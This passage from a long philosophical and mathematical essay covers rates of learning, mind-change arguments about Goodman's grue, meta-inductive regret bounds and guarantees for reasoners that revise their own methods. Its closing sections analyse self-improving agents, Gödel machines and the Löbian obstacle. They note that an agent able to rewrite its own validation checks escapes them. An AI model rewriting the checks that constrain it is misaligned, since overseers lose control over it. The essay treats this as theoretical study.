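Even this promise is sometimes impossible. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that some learners are universally consistent, meaning that their expected error approaches the lowest possible value on every source. One such learner predicts the majority label among the most similar past examples. But Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi showed that no universally consistent learner has a guaranteed speed of convergence. For any learner and any sequence $R(n)$ that approaches 0, however slowly, there is a source on which the learner's expected error is at least $R(n)$ for infinitely many $n$.

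Suppose a telephone company tosses a coin for each twelve-digit number to decide whether to connect it, and someone dials numbers at random to learn which are connected. After a billion calls, she has tried at most one number in a thousand and can only guess about the rest, so her error is still almost 50%. It will approach 0 once she has tried nearly all the numbers, but that would take far longer if they had twenty digits. By mixing numbers of many lengths, with the longer ones rarer, one can construct a source on which the error exceeds $R(n)$ again and again. The learner in this example didn't start with absurd assumptions, and no other learner would do better on average.

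Bousquet and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial classes, only three rates are possible.

The error shrinks exponentially if the grower's thermometer shows only whole degrees. Say seedlings survive at −3°C or above, and she predicts survival down to the lowest temperature at which she has seen it. Once she has seen a seedling survive at −3°C, she makes no more mistakes. If the thermometer reads −3°C on 1% of nights, the chance that she hasn't seen a seedling survive at that temperature after $n$ nights is $0.99^n$, which is about 37% after 100 nights and below 1% after 500.

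If the thermometer is exact, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. There is then always a gap between the warmest temperature that killed a seedling and the coldest that one survived, and this gap typically shrinks at the same rate. Any other learner also does no better on some source.

The error can shrink **arbitrarily slowly** if the learner considers every possible rule, as the telephone caller does.

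Which rate applies depends on a game between a learner and an opponent. In each round, the opponent names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent declares her wrong. At least one rule in the class must always fit all the labels he has declared. With exact temperatures he can go on forever, because there is always another temperature between the warmest one declared fatal and the coldest one declared safe. With whole degrees, he eventually runs out of temperatures between them. If the opponent can't go on forever, the rate is exponential. If he can, the rate depends on a harder game, in which he names one input in the first round, two in the second, and so on. In each round, the learner names one pattern of labels for those inputs that she thinks won't occur, and he declares that it does. The rate is arbitrarily slow if he can keep this up forever and linear if he can't.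 His winning strategies in the two games are called an infinite Littlestone tree and an infinite VCL tree.

An exponential rate doesn't imply PAC learning. Suppose an inspector knows that all the faulty items in a warehouse come from one batch. She also knows that batch $k$ contains $k$ items, any of which may be faulty. The VC dimension is infinite, because batches can be arbitrarily large and have any pattern of faults, so no sample size is enough for every source. But once she finds a faulty item, she knows the batch, and only finitely many rules remain. Her error then shrinks exponentially.

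This example also shows that a rate guarantees little about finite time. If every item she sees comes from a batch of a trillion, she is in the same position as the telephone caller. After a billion items, she still has to guess about almost all the rest, although her error is shrinking at an exponential rate. A learner who gives nonsense answers to the first billion examples and then switches to the best method also has an exponential rate, because a larger $C$ makes the bound hold for those early examples too. Rates therefore show which classes eventually allow fast learning, but on their own they don't justify a current answer or give a time by which the answers will be accurate.

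### Rates with noisy data

The 2020 theorem assumes that rules in the class can fit the source perfectly or arbitrarily closely. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, drop this assumption and measure how much worse the learner does than the best rule in the class. They find four possible rates, compared with three in the 2020 theorem.

| Class of rules | Rate if the class fits the source | Rate for any source |
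|---|---|---|
| Finite | Exponential | Exponential |
| Infinite, but the opponent can't win the first game (whole-degree thresholds) | Exponential | Just short of exponential |
| The opponent can win only the first game (exact thresholds) | $1/n$ | Somewhat faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| The opponent can win both games (all rules) | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

"Just short of exponential" means that learners can achieve any given rate slower than exponential, but not an exponential rate. "Somewhat faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$" means that one learner converges faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ on every source, but no single faster rate holds for all sources.

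A common policy is to pick whichever rule has made the fewest errors so far. According to *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025), the possible rates for this policy on noisy data are exponential, faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, and arbitrarily slow, so the near-exponential rate is not among them. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) extends the framework to questions with more than two labels and reports another three-way division. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) applies the definitions to a seller who uses data to increase revenue.

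Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, ask whether one method can combine the best worst-case bound at every sample size with an exponential rate on every fixed source. In their setting, a forecaster has a list of $M$ formulas and wants the smallest average squared error. If the best formula beats the next best by $\Delta$, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the formula with the best record so far is the wrong choice with probability at most

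$$M e^{-\Delta^2 n/8}.$$

With two formulas, about 3,000 observations bring this below 5% if $\Delta = 0.1$, but she needs about 295,000 if $\Delta = 0.01$. Since she doesn't know $\Delta$, she can't tell in advance how many observations she will need to find the best formula. For a good worst-case bound, she should average the formulas' predictions, because that protects her when two formulas are hard to tell apart. Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that one way of averaging, called Q-aggregation, achieves both aims if the list is finite, and that for some infinite lists no method can.

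### Green, grue and changes of mind

Formal learning theorists reply to the finite-time objection without using probabilities. They require an inquirer to converge with as few **mind changes** as possible. A mind change occurs when the inquirer replaces her current conjecture with a different one, so moving from a question mark to a first conjecture doesn't count.

The jeweller in the earlier example assumes that her emeralds will either all be green or be green up to some point and blue from then on. Each hypothesis with a switch to blue is a version of Goodman's "all grue". If she conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald appears, she changes her mind at most once, because she can identify the true grue hypothesis from the first blue emerald.

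Suppose that after one green emerald she conjectures instead that the first three are green and the rest blue. If the fourth is green, she has to give this up. She must move to "all green" at some point, or she would never find the truth if all the emeralds are green. The next emerald may then be blue, which would force a second change. She may need more changes if she tries other grue hypotheses first.

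This argument does not depend on "grue" being a defective word. Schulte notes that people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would reach the same verdict, though they would describe the conjectures differently. Salmon's and Goodman's solutions, by contrast, had to favour some words over others.

The same reasoning rules out answering "not all black" for the first billion black ravens. An ornithologist who did this would eventually have to switch to "all black", and a white raven could then force her to switch back, whereas the bold method never needs more than one change. But she would also need at most one change if she gave no answer for the first billion ravens and then followed the bold method. Minimising mind changes therefore restricts what an inquirer may conjecture now, but not how long she may wait before giving an answer.

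### The Ockham theorems

To generalise the argument, learning theorists rank hypotheses by simplicity, with higher ranks for simpler hypotheses. They give rank 0 to every hypothesis that some finite series of observations would verify, and set these aside. They then give rank 1 to every hypothesis that such a series would verify if the remaining hypotheses were the only possible ones, and so on. In the jeweller's problem, every grue hypothesis has rank 0 and "all green" has rank 1.

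Now suppose she thinks the colour may also switch back to green once. Hypotheses with two switches have rank 0, those with one switch have rank 1, and "all green" has rank 2. Some method is sure to converge with at most $n$ mind changes if and only if this procedure gives every hypothesis a rank of at most $n$. The jeweller's weaker assumption therefore means she may have to change her mind one more time. In the problem of the swans with finitely many exceptions, no finite sample verifies either hypothesis, so the procedure can't start. A method can converge there, but no method has a limit on its mind changes.

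The Ockham theorem describes the methods that achieve the lowest possible limit on mind changes. Such a method conjectures only the uniquely simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and drops it only when the data refute it. The theorem doesn't imply that simple hypotheses are more often true. Kelly compares these methods to a straight highway, which leads to the same place as the back roads but with fewer turns.

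Only Schulte's method minimises mind changes in the search for conservation laws. It needs at most one change for each known particle, or about 200 in all. In other problems, an inquirer can avoid unnecessary changes only by delaying an answer. If two causal diagrams explain the observed correlations with equally few direct links, for example, a researcher who picks one may soon have to switch to the other.

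In 2015, Konstantin Genin and Kelly proposed counting only **regressive** mind changes, in which an inquirer gives up a true hypothesis for a false one. Such changes are clearly worse than replacing one falsehood with another, so the case for avoiding them is stronger. But this standard no longer excludes grue. If the jeweller conjectures that only the first three emeralds are green, she gives up a falsehood when the fourth is green too. If she then keeps to "all green" until she sees a blue emerald, she gives up another falsehood, so neither change is regressive.

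The standard still excludes the ornithologist who begins with "not all black" and later switches to "all black". If the two-billionth raven is white, her first answer was true and she gave it up. The jeweller's case differs because her question has many possible answers, while the ornithologist's has only two. If the jeweller asked only whether all emeralds are green, a grue conjecture would amount to "no", and she could abandon a truth in the same way. Whether the standard allows the jeweller to project grue therefore depends on how finely her question divides the possibilities.

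Genin and Kelly prove a second Ockham theorem. Here, one hypothesis is simpler than another if all data that fit the first would also fit the second, as any points on a straight line also fit a quadratic curve. An inquirer who never returns to a conjecture she has given up must always choose a hypothesis for which no simpler one fits the data.

Genin found that common statistical methods sometimes become less reliable as the sample grows. For example, a method might have a 90% chance of showing that an effective vaccine works in a trial with 1,000 patients, but only an 80% chance with 1,500. In many problems, however, a statistician can choose a method that keeps each such drop small.

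### Which worlds the jeweller allows

The argument for projecting green depends on the jeweller's background assumptions. Schulte mentions versions of the problem in which minimising mind changes favours grue, and one is easy to construct. Suppose the jeweller is sure that the first 100 emeralds are green, but thinks the later ones may be all blue, blue for a while and then green forever, or all green.

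If she projects "green up to the hundredth, then blue", she needs at most one change, because the first green emerald after the hundredth settles the matter. If she projects "all green" and the next emerald is blue, she must eventually conjecture that the rest are blue too, and a later green one would force a second change. So under these assumptions she should project grue, although her first 100 observations are the same as before.

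Few people would share these assumptions, but counting mind changes gives no reason to reject them. Counting mind changes replaces Goodman's question of which predicates to project with the question of which worlds to take seriously. If the jeweller takes every sequence of green and blue seriously, no method has a limit on its mind changes.

### Demanding the strongest success available

Hanti Lin gives a more general reply in a 2022 paper on modes of convergence, arguing that an inquirer should not settle for convergence in the limit if her problem allows something stronger. For example, if any non-black raven must appear among the first 500, a method that gives nonsense for the first billion ravens still converges, but other methods reach the right answer by the 500th raven.

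If no deadline is possible, an inquirer can still demand **stable** convergence, where a method never gives up the truth once it has reached it. This rules out starting with "not all black", for the reason that Genin and Kelly gave. Lin extends the idea to the hidden white raven problem, where no method can succeed in every world. He asks for stable convergence in "almost all" worlds, in the topological sense of that phrase, and in a set of worlds that no method could enlarge. He proves that a method with these properties never concludes from black ravens alone that some raven is not black.

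Lin's proposal restricts what an inquirer may say now more than requiring convergence alone does. However, stability still allows her to stay silent until she has observed a billion ravens, and the proposal can't supply a deadline where none is achievable.

There may also be no single strongest kind of success. On the infinite lists that Høgsgaard and colleagues studied, a forecaster can have the best worst-case bound or exponential rates, but not both. If she keeps her worst-case excess error below a small multiple of $1/\sqrt{n}$, her probability of failure on some fixed source will shrink no faster than about $e^{-c\sqrt{n}}$, rather than at the exponential rate $e^{-cn}$. She has to weigh protection on her present sample against faster improvement later.

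## Choosing among methods by their track record

Error bounds for ratios require independent observations, and limits on mind changes require an inquirer to rule out most worlds in advance. Another finite-time guarantee is weaker, so it needs neither assumption and holds on every data sequence. It guarantees that a forecaster will do almost as well as the best method whose forecasts she can see, though she may still be wrong. Her **regret** towards a method is her total loss so far minus that method's total loss on the same data, where a loss measures how far a forecast was from what happened.

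Computer scientists proved this guarantee in the study of "prediction with expert advice", and the philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used it to build a successor to Reichenbach's vindication. Reichenbach's reply to the clairvoyant left a gap, because an inductivist who learns to trust her may still predict events worse than she does. In *Reichenbach's best alternative account to the problem of induction*, Schurz (2021) closes this gap by letting the inductivist use the clairvoyant's forecasts. He calls this **meta-induction**, or induction applied to the track records of methods, and distinguishes it from **object-induction**, which is applied to the events themselves.

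Every method fails on some data sequence where a rival succeeds, so no method can be the best of all possible methods. Schurz therefore compares the meta-inductivist only with methods whose forecasts the meta-inductivist can observe and use.

### Why copying the leader fails

The obvious policy of copying whichever method has the best record works well if the leading method seldom changes, but it can fail badly otherwise.

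Suppose a farmer predicts each evening whether it will rain the next day, using two almanacs. One always forecasts rain and the other always forecasts dry weather. She copies the one with the better record, or the rain almanac if they are tied. If the weather alternates between dry and rainy days, starting with a dry one, she is wrong every day. On the first day she expects rain and it stays dry. That puts the dry almanac ahead, so she expects a dry second day, but it rains and the almanacs are tied again. After 1,000 days she has been wrong 1,000 times and each almanac 500 times.

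A cleverer way of choosing doesn't help if she has to forecast either "rain" or "dry". Whatever rule she uses, the weather could be the opposite of her forecast every day, while one of the two almanacs would be right on at least half of those days. To avoid this, she has to hedge by forecasting a number between 0 (certain to be dry) and 1 (certain to rain).

### The weighting algorithm

Each method starts with a weight of 1. In every round, the farmer does the following:

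1. She collects the methods' forecasts for the next event.
2. She takes the average of these forecasts, weighted by the methods' current weights, as her own forecast.
3. Once she knows what happened, she multiplies each method's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the method's loss in that round and $\eta$ is a positive number called the **learning rate**.

Suppose she now hears forecasts from a weather service and from a neighbour who claims to foresee the weather. A method's loss is the distance between its forecast and the outcome. She sets $\eta = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so a loss of 1 divides its weight by 4.

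| Day | Service's forecast | Neighbour's forecast | Service's share of the weight | Farmer's forecast | Outcome | Loss of service / neighbour / farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.375 | Rain (1) | 0.25 / 1 / 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.739 | 0.446 | Dry (0) | 0.25 / 1 / 0.446 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.778 | Rain (1) | 0.25 / 0 / 0.222 |

After the first day the weights are $4^{-0.25} \approx 0.707$ for the service and $4^{-1} = 0.25$ for the neighbour. The service's share is therefore 0.707/0.957, or 0.739, and the farmer's second forecast is 0.739 × 0.25 + 0.261 × 1 = 0.446. On the third day the neighbour is exactly right, so the service's share drops from 0.889 to 0.85. Over the three days the service has lost 0.75, the neighbour 2 and the farmer 1.29, so her regret relative to the service is 0.54.

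With the two almanacs and alternating weather, a farmer who uses this algorithm with a learning rate of 0.074 always forecasts close to 0.5. Her total loss over 1,000 days is about 509, compared with 500 for each almanac and 1,000 for someone who copies the leader.

### How large the regret can be

The guarantee applies to losses between 0 and 1 that are **convex** in the forecast, meaning that the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the separate losses. The distance and the squared distance are both convex. If there are $m$ methods and the farmer knows that there will be $n$ rounds, she should set $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln m / n}$. Her average regret per round towards the best method is then at most

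$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2n}}.$$

The proof follows the sum of all the weights, which starts at $m$. Let $F$ be the farmer's total loss after $n$ rounds and $B$ the best method's. Each round multiplies the sum by the weighted average of $e^{-\eta\ell}$. By the inequality that Hoeffding used for his bound, this factor is at most $e^{-\eta\bar\ell + \eta^2/8}$, where $\bar\ell$ is the weighted average of the methods' losses. Convexity ensures that the farmer's own loss is no more than $\bar\ell$. After $n$ rounds the sum is therefore at most $m e^{-\eta F + n\eta^2/8}$. It is also at least $e^{-\eta B}$, the weight of the best method alone. Taking logarithms gives

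$$F - B \le \frac{\ln m}{\eta} + \frac{\eta n}{8}.$$

A higher learning rate reduces the first term and increases the second. The recommended value makes them equal, so the total regret is at most $\sqrt{n \ln m / 2}$, and dividing by $n$ gives the bound.

For 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.034. With a million methods it rises only to 0.083. The averages in the proof are over the farmer's own weights, so she needs no assumption about the weather. The bound holds even if rain has no limiting frequency and the methods' success rates never settle.

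If the farmer doesn't know how long she will be forecasting, she can lower the learning rate as she goes. Schurz gives a bound of $1.78\sqrt{\ln m/n}$ that holds after every round and is about 0.085 in the same example. For 10 methods, this bound is above 1 in the first seven rounds, so it guarantees nothing in those rounds. Sterkenburg reports in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that for bounded convex losses in general, no strategy can make the regret shrink at a faster rate than $\sqrt{\ln m/n}$.

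Some losses allow a stronger guarantee. The **logarithmic loss** is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. With this loss and $\eta = 1$, the algorithm is the same as Bayesian conditionalization with each method as a hypothesis and equal prior probabilities. The inequality for mixtures, with every weight equal to $1/m$, then implies that the total regret never exceeds $\ln m$. For 10 methods the bound is about 2.3, however long the farmer forecasts. Unlike a Bayesian learner's convergence to the truth, this result doesn't require any of the methods to be correct.

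The gardener can use the algorithm on Reichenbach's own problem by forecasting the share of red flowers in each new batch of 100. Suppose exactly 60 in every batch are red. The rule that adds a million imaginary observations is off by about 0.1 each time, while the straight rule is almost exactly right. With a learning rate tuned for 1,000 batches, the algorithm ends up giving the first rule less than 0.1% of the weight, long before that rule's estimates converge.

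### What the pool leaves out

The farmer who averages the two almanacs loses about half a point a day, although the weather obviously alternates. Neither almanac forecasts alternation, and her guarantee covers only the methods in her pool, so if they all predict badly, she will too. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) acknowledges that an optimal method may be only the best of a set of bad methods.

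The farmer also has to see each forecast before she makes her own. A clairvoyant who keeps her forecasts in sealed envelopes could be right every day while the farmer does no better than chance.

Some decisions don't allow hedging. For example, the farmer must either harvest a field or leave it. She could choose her forecast at random, predicting rain with a probability equal to her weighted average. The bound then applies to her expected loss if the weather doesn't depend on the random draw. Schurz prefers a group of meta-inductivists who each predict either rain or no rain, in proportion to the weights, because this doesn't require that assumption. However, the guarantee then covers only the group's average success, and rounding makes it slightly weaker.

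The regret bound is compatible with the "no free lunch" theorems, under which all methods have the same expected loss if the prior is uniform, making every sequence equally probable. Over 1,000 days she never does more than 18.6 points worse than the rain almanac, and if it never rains she does at least 981 points better, but averaged over all sequences, her many small deficits cancel her larger gains. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, emphasises that the theorems don't depend on this uniform prior, since loosely speaking as many priors favour any one method over another as the reverse. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that meta-induction isn't tied to any particular prior. The regret bound does hold without one, so she needs no prior to be protected against falling far behind, though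 she does need one to claim a lower expected loss than a rival.

### From track records to science

This justifies only meta-induction, while Hume asked about ordinary induction. Schurz therefore adds that scientific methods have predicted better than horoscopes and soothsayers, so a meta-inductivist should currently favour them. He thinks this appeal to past success isn't circular, because choosing methods by their record already has a mathematical justification.

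Sterkenburg replies that science needs more than the best record. Suppose science competes with nine rivals for 1,000 rounds, with the learning rate set for that horizon. If its average loss is 0.2 lower than each rival's, it has nearly all the weight. If the difference is only 0.01, it has about 30%, and the rivals could pull the forecast far from what science predicts. Schurz's argument therefore requires a large lead. People who trust faith healers may also disagree about what the record is.

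Even when one method has a large lead, the regret bound doesn't determine tomorrow's forecast. The bound allows a total regret of up to 34 over 1,000 rounds, and one absurd forecast adds at most 1. Sterkenburg suggests a stricter standard, under which the best strategy is the one with the lowest possible worst-case regret. He argues that the weighted averages come close enough to that strategy for their forecasts to be partly justified as well.

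He also points out that the argument justifies following science only for now, because a rival might start to do better. If science has a large lead, the meta-inductivist can be slow to notice the change. Suppose science has lost 100 points and each rival 300, and from tomorrow science is always completely wrong and the rivals are always exactly right. At the same learning rate, science keeps more than half the weight for about 184 more rounds. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the bound compares the farmer with the best single method over the whole record, and science still has the lowest total loss at that point.

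Eckhart Arnold and Sterkenburg have also objected that the argument supports predictions about the next events, whereas scientists infer general laws too. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz (2024) develops a way to justify some generalisations by their predictive record, but concedes that laws supposed to hold for all time need principles beyond meta-induction.

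This is one reason Briesen prefers to apply the straight rule to methods' success rates. People can count how often a method's proposed laws have failed even if those laws aren't numbers between 0 and 1. He also thinks Schurz weakens the motive for defending object-induction, since scientists could switch to the optimal meta-inductive method. But Briesen's proposal has no short-run guarantee. If several methods are reliable, he suggests following the best and switching only when another leads by a set margin. This prevents constant switching, but the weather could still be the opposite of whatever the chosen method forecasts.

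### New methods and methods with the same record

Arnold objected in 2010 that optimality breaks down for infinite pools. Suppose a pool contains one method for every possible sequence of wet and dry days. One method will be right every day, but the methods with perfect records so far always disagree about tomorrow, so the farmer can't match the one that is always right. With logarithmic loss, she can handle an endless numbered list of methods by giving them unequal starting weights that add up to 1. Her total regret towards a method with starting weight $w$ is then at most $-\ln w$, which is 6.9 for a weight of 1/1,024. But this bound is weaker for methods further down the list, and there are too many possible weather sequences to fit on even an endless list.

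In a follow-up paper, Sterkenburg (2019) argued that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that still holds as the pool of methods expands, since a guarantee about existing methods doesn't cover ones invented later.

Schurz replied in *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) by extending his theorem to pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. The bound depends on $(\ln m)/n$, where $m$ is the number of methods and $n$ is the number of rounds. If the farmer adds one method a day, this ratio is about 0.007 after 1,000 days and keeps shrinking. If the pool doubles every day, the ratio stays at $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. He also covers some infinite pools, as long as the number of groups of methods with different predictions grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

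These extensions limit the extra loss from considering new methods, but they don't determine which methods belong in the pool. A hybrid that follows science until tonight and horoscopes from tomorrow, a version of Goodman's "grue", has exactly the same past losses as science. If both were in the pool from the start, they have the same weight tonight. If the horoscopes do badly, the hybrid will soon lose its weight, but its record gives no reason to reject it before then.

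Sterkenburg avoids having to define induction by comparing scientific method as a whole with the alternatives people have actually proposed. That excludes the hybrid only until someone proposes it. The farmer could count a new method's record from the day she first hears of it, which would deny the hybrid credit for science's past record but also deny a good new theory credit for explaining all the old data. She needs another reason to treat them differently. Schurz has extended his theorem to sequences of methods and applied it to Goodman's problem, but a regret bound can't by itself distinguish two methods that have made the same predictions so far.

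Critics therefore disagree about how much the second step achieves. Sterkenburg thinks that, apart from the problem of the pool, the argument comes "remarkably close" to justifying induction, at least for now. In *Crossing Levels*, Henderson (2023) examines how the justification is supposed to pass from meta-induction to object-induction and concludes that Schurz has not yet solved Hume's problem.

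## Guarantees for a reasoner that revises its own method

A farmer who weights forecasts by their past accuracy can learn to rely on different methods over time while keeping the same weighting rule, but a reasoner that revises its own method may replace that rule too.

### When switching is harmless

As the ravens example showed, a reviser can switch freely among finitely many methods that each converge to the right answer and still converge to it herself, because in any world there is a stage after which all the methods are right. With infinitely many methods, there may be no such stage, so she can be wrong forever even though every method she adopts converges to the right answer.

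She can still use an infinite collection safely if her policy ensures that she switches only finitely often in every world. She then eventually settles on one method, and that method converges. She can also switch forever if she knows a deadline for each method and never adopts one before its deadline has passed.

These results require every method in the collection to converge; having a correct method for each world is not enough. The astronomer in the earlier example wants to know whether a radio source will burst infinitely often, and she treats every sequence of bursts as possible. One of her methods always answers "yes" and another always answers "no", so in every world one of the two is right from the start. But no rule for switching between them is guaranteed to settle on the right one, because following such a rule would itself be a method that converges to the right answer in every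 world, and no such method exists for this question.

### When a reviser can reach new rules

A similar problem arises in finite samples. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider an agent that learns a rule from examples and may also change the class of rules it chooses from. They assume that the examples are independent draws from a fixed source, and that an answer is simply right or wrong. Take the union of all the classes $H$ that the agent's revision policy could ever lead it to. They prove that this union allows PAC learning, with one sample size that is enough for every source, if and only if

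$$\text{VC}\Big(\bigcup_{H \text{ reachable}} H\Big) < \infty.$$

Limiting the VC dimension of each class is not enough to limit the VC dimension of their union. Suppose someone is learning which telephone numbers are connected, and each of her classes contains a single rule, which lists finitely many numbers as connected and treats all others as dead. Each class has a VC dimension of 0. But if she can move to any such class, the rules available to her can label any finite set of numbers in every possible way, so the union of the classes has an infinite VC dimension.

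Wang and colleagues illustrate how an agent could end up in this position. A learner classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial, and it may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score. A polynomial of degree $d$ can fit any labels on $d+1$ points, so degree 9 is enough to fit ten examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Raising the degree never worsens the best available fit, so an agent scored on fit has no reason to stop.

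Under one proposal, the agent accepts a revision only if it passes two tests. The new class must lie within a fixed family of bounded VC dimension, and the new rule must do better than the current one on a separate validation sample by a set margin. Suppose the validation sample is large enough to measure the error of every rule in the family to within one percentage point. If the agent requires an improvement of four points, errors in the two measurements can account for at most two of them, so the true error falls by at least two points with each revision. An agent that starts with an error of 30% can therefore make at most ten revisions if the best rule in the family has an error of 10%.

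The proof applies the standard theorem about VC dimension to the union, so it concerns only uniform convergence. Even if the union's dimension is infinite, the agent's error may still shrink on the source it faces. For example, if the reachable classes form a numbered list and each has a finite dimension, an agent that moves down the list slowly enough can approach the lowest error that any of them allows. The agent still converges, but it loses the guarantee of reaching a given accuracy on every source by a sample size fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues recognise that a cap that rises with the sample size gives a series of separate finite-sample guarantees, not a single PAC guarantee.

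The two tests also protect the agent only as long as it doesn't rewrite them. Wang and colleagues observe that if the agent can change the guardian, "the guardian must also be guarded", and they don't claim to have solved this regress.

### Methods that test other methods

Kevin Kelly analysed such regresses in "Naturalism Logicized", a chapter of Nola and Sankey's *After Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend* (2000), and returned to them in *How to Do Things with an Infinite Regress* (2007). The earlier work was a response to Laudan, who had proposed testing methods by their historical record, using a version of the straight rule. Kelly objected that historians can't observe in the record whether a method reached the truth. He also thought Laudan had not explained what a chain of methods testing methods would achieve.

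Kelly calls the set of worlds in which a method succeeds its **presupposition**. A second method can test whether this presupposition is true. Suppose an ornithologist wants to know whether exactly one raven is white. Method A answers "no" until the first white raven appears and "yes" from then on, so it presupposes that there won't be a second. Method B classifies A as reliable until a second white raven appears. She can combine them by accepting A's answer while B classifies A as reliable and reversing it otherwise.

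| White ravens so far | A: is exactly one white? | B: is A reliable? | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Yes | No |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 or more | Yes | No | No |

A and B each change their output at most once, and the combined method changes its answer at most twice. Unlike A alone, the combined method is right in every world.

The same construction works for any finite chain if each method always settles on an answer, right or wrong, and the last method succeeds in every world. The inquirer starts with the last method and works backwards, reversing each answer whenever the corrected verdict on it is negative. If the methods in the chain need at most two, three and one mind changes, the combined method needs at most six. Adding tests lets her rely on weaker assumptions, but she may have to change her mind more often and wait longer for the right answer.

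A chain of methods can be useless if the methods are not guaranteed to settle on an answer. Suppose method A alternates between "yes" and "no" forever without looking at any ravens, and method B always reports that A is unreliable. B is right, but the reasoner learns nothing about ravens from either method.

A chain without a last method can still be useful. For example, an infinite team could check whether all ravens are black. The first member looks for an exception among ravens 1 to 10, the second objects if the first exception appears among ravens 11 to 20, the third if it appears among ravens 21 to 30, and so on. Every member will miss an exception that comes too late, but each is reliable in more worlds than the one before, and in every world some member is reliable. An ornithologist who answers "not all black" as soon as anyone objects is using the bold method, which always converges.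 Kelly proves that any chain of refuting methods with these properties is equivalent to a single refuting method.

Other endless chains achieve less. Suppose a team investigates whether a radio source will burst forever. The first member answers "no" until she sees a burst after day 1, then "yes". For every later day $k$, member $k$ gives her first verdict on that day. If there is a burst that day, she objects that the members before her will get it wrong, and she withdraws her objection at the next burst. If the last burst is on day 70, member 70 correctly objects forever. If the bursts never stop, every member who objects eventually withdraws her objection, but each new burst brings an objection from another member. The astronomer can therefore settle on "no" if the source stops, but she may never settle on "yes" if it doesn't. Although each member changes her mind at most once, the team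 does no better than the astronomer could alone.

If reliability doesn't have to increase along the chain, every hypothesis has an endless chain in which, in each world, some method is right. For example, the first method can always answer "yes" and the second can always report that the first is unreliable. One of them is right for any hypothesis, and adding more methods doesn't change this. So a reviser can't defend her method just by pointing out that she has another method for checking it, and another for checking that one.

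### Revising only on proof

A reviser could also change her method only when she can prove that the change is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that does this. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, initial code, what is known about its environment, and the quantity it should maximise, such as total reward. The searcher looks for new code together with a proof that switching to it now would give a higher expected total than leaving the machine as it is. When it finds one, the machine switches. The new code may replace any part of the old code, including the searcher.

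If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for a better replacement. Schmidhuber concludes that every switch is globally optimal in this sense if the axioms are consistent.

Consistent axioms seem too weak to support this conclusion. In one of his examples, the initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing, while the axioms imply that pressing a lever repeatedly earns the maximum reward. The machine can easily prove that it should skip the set-up and press the lever. But suppose the real lever stops giving rewards after a day. The axioms may still be consistent, and the machine will still find the proof, but switching will leave it worse off. The guarantee therefore requires the axioms to be true.

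Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks time or memory. The initial search can also be very slow. It runs many proof-writing programs and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of twenty instructions gets about one part in $10^{20}$ of the time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write the proof, the machine may need around $10^{23}$ steps to find it, which would take about three million years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in its order of complexity because this factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after it finds a proof that the change is worthwhile.

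### Trusting a successor that uses the same axioms

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to revision by proof in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove in a formal theory $T$ that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory but is better at finding proofs. Before building it, the agent has to prove that the successor's actions will be safe. It knows only that the successor will have proved each of them safe in $T$. So if $S$ is the statement that some action is safe, the agent needs to prove in $T$ that

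$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } S, \text{ then } S \text{ is true.}$$

By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, $T$ can prove this only if it can already prove $S$ itself.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose that $T$ proves the conditional statement above. If we add "not $S$" to $T$ as an axiom, the enlarged theory proves that $T$ doesn't prove $S$. This amounts to proving its own consistency, since adding "not $S$" to $T$ causes a contradiction only if $T$ proves $S$. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, which means that $T$ proves $S$.

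The agent can therefore approve the successor's actions only by proving each one safe in advance, which leaves it little reason to build a better prover. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust a successor the **Löbian obstacle**. The agent could give its successor a weaker theory if its own theory assumes that the weaker one is sound, but then each generation's theory must be weaker than the previous one's.

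A Gödel machine faces the same difficulty if the value of a rewrite depends on what the new code will later prove. Schmidhuber's theorem doesn't remove the difficulty, because it applies only to rewrites for which the machine has already found a proof.

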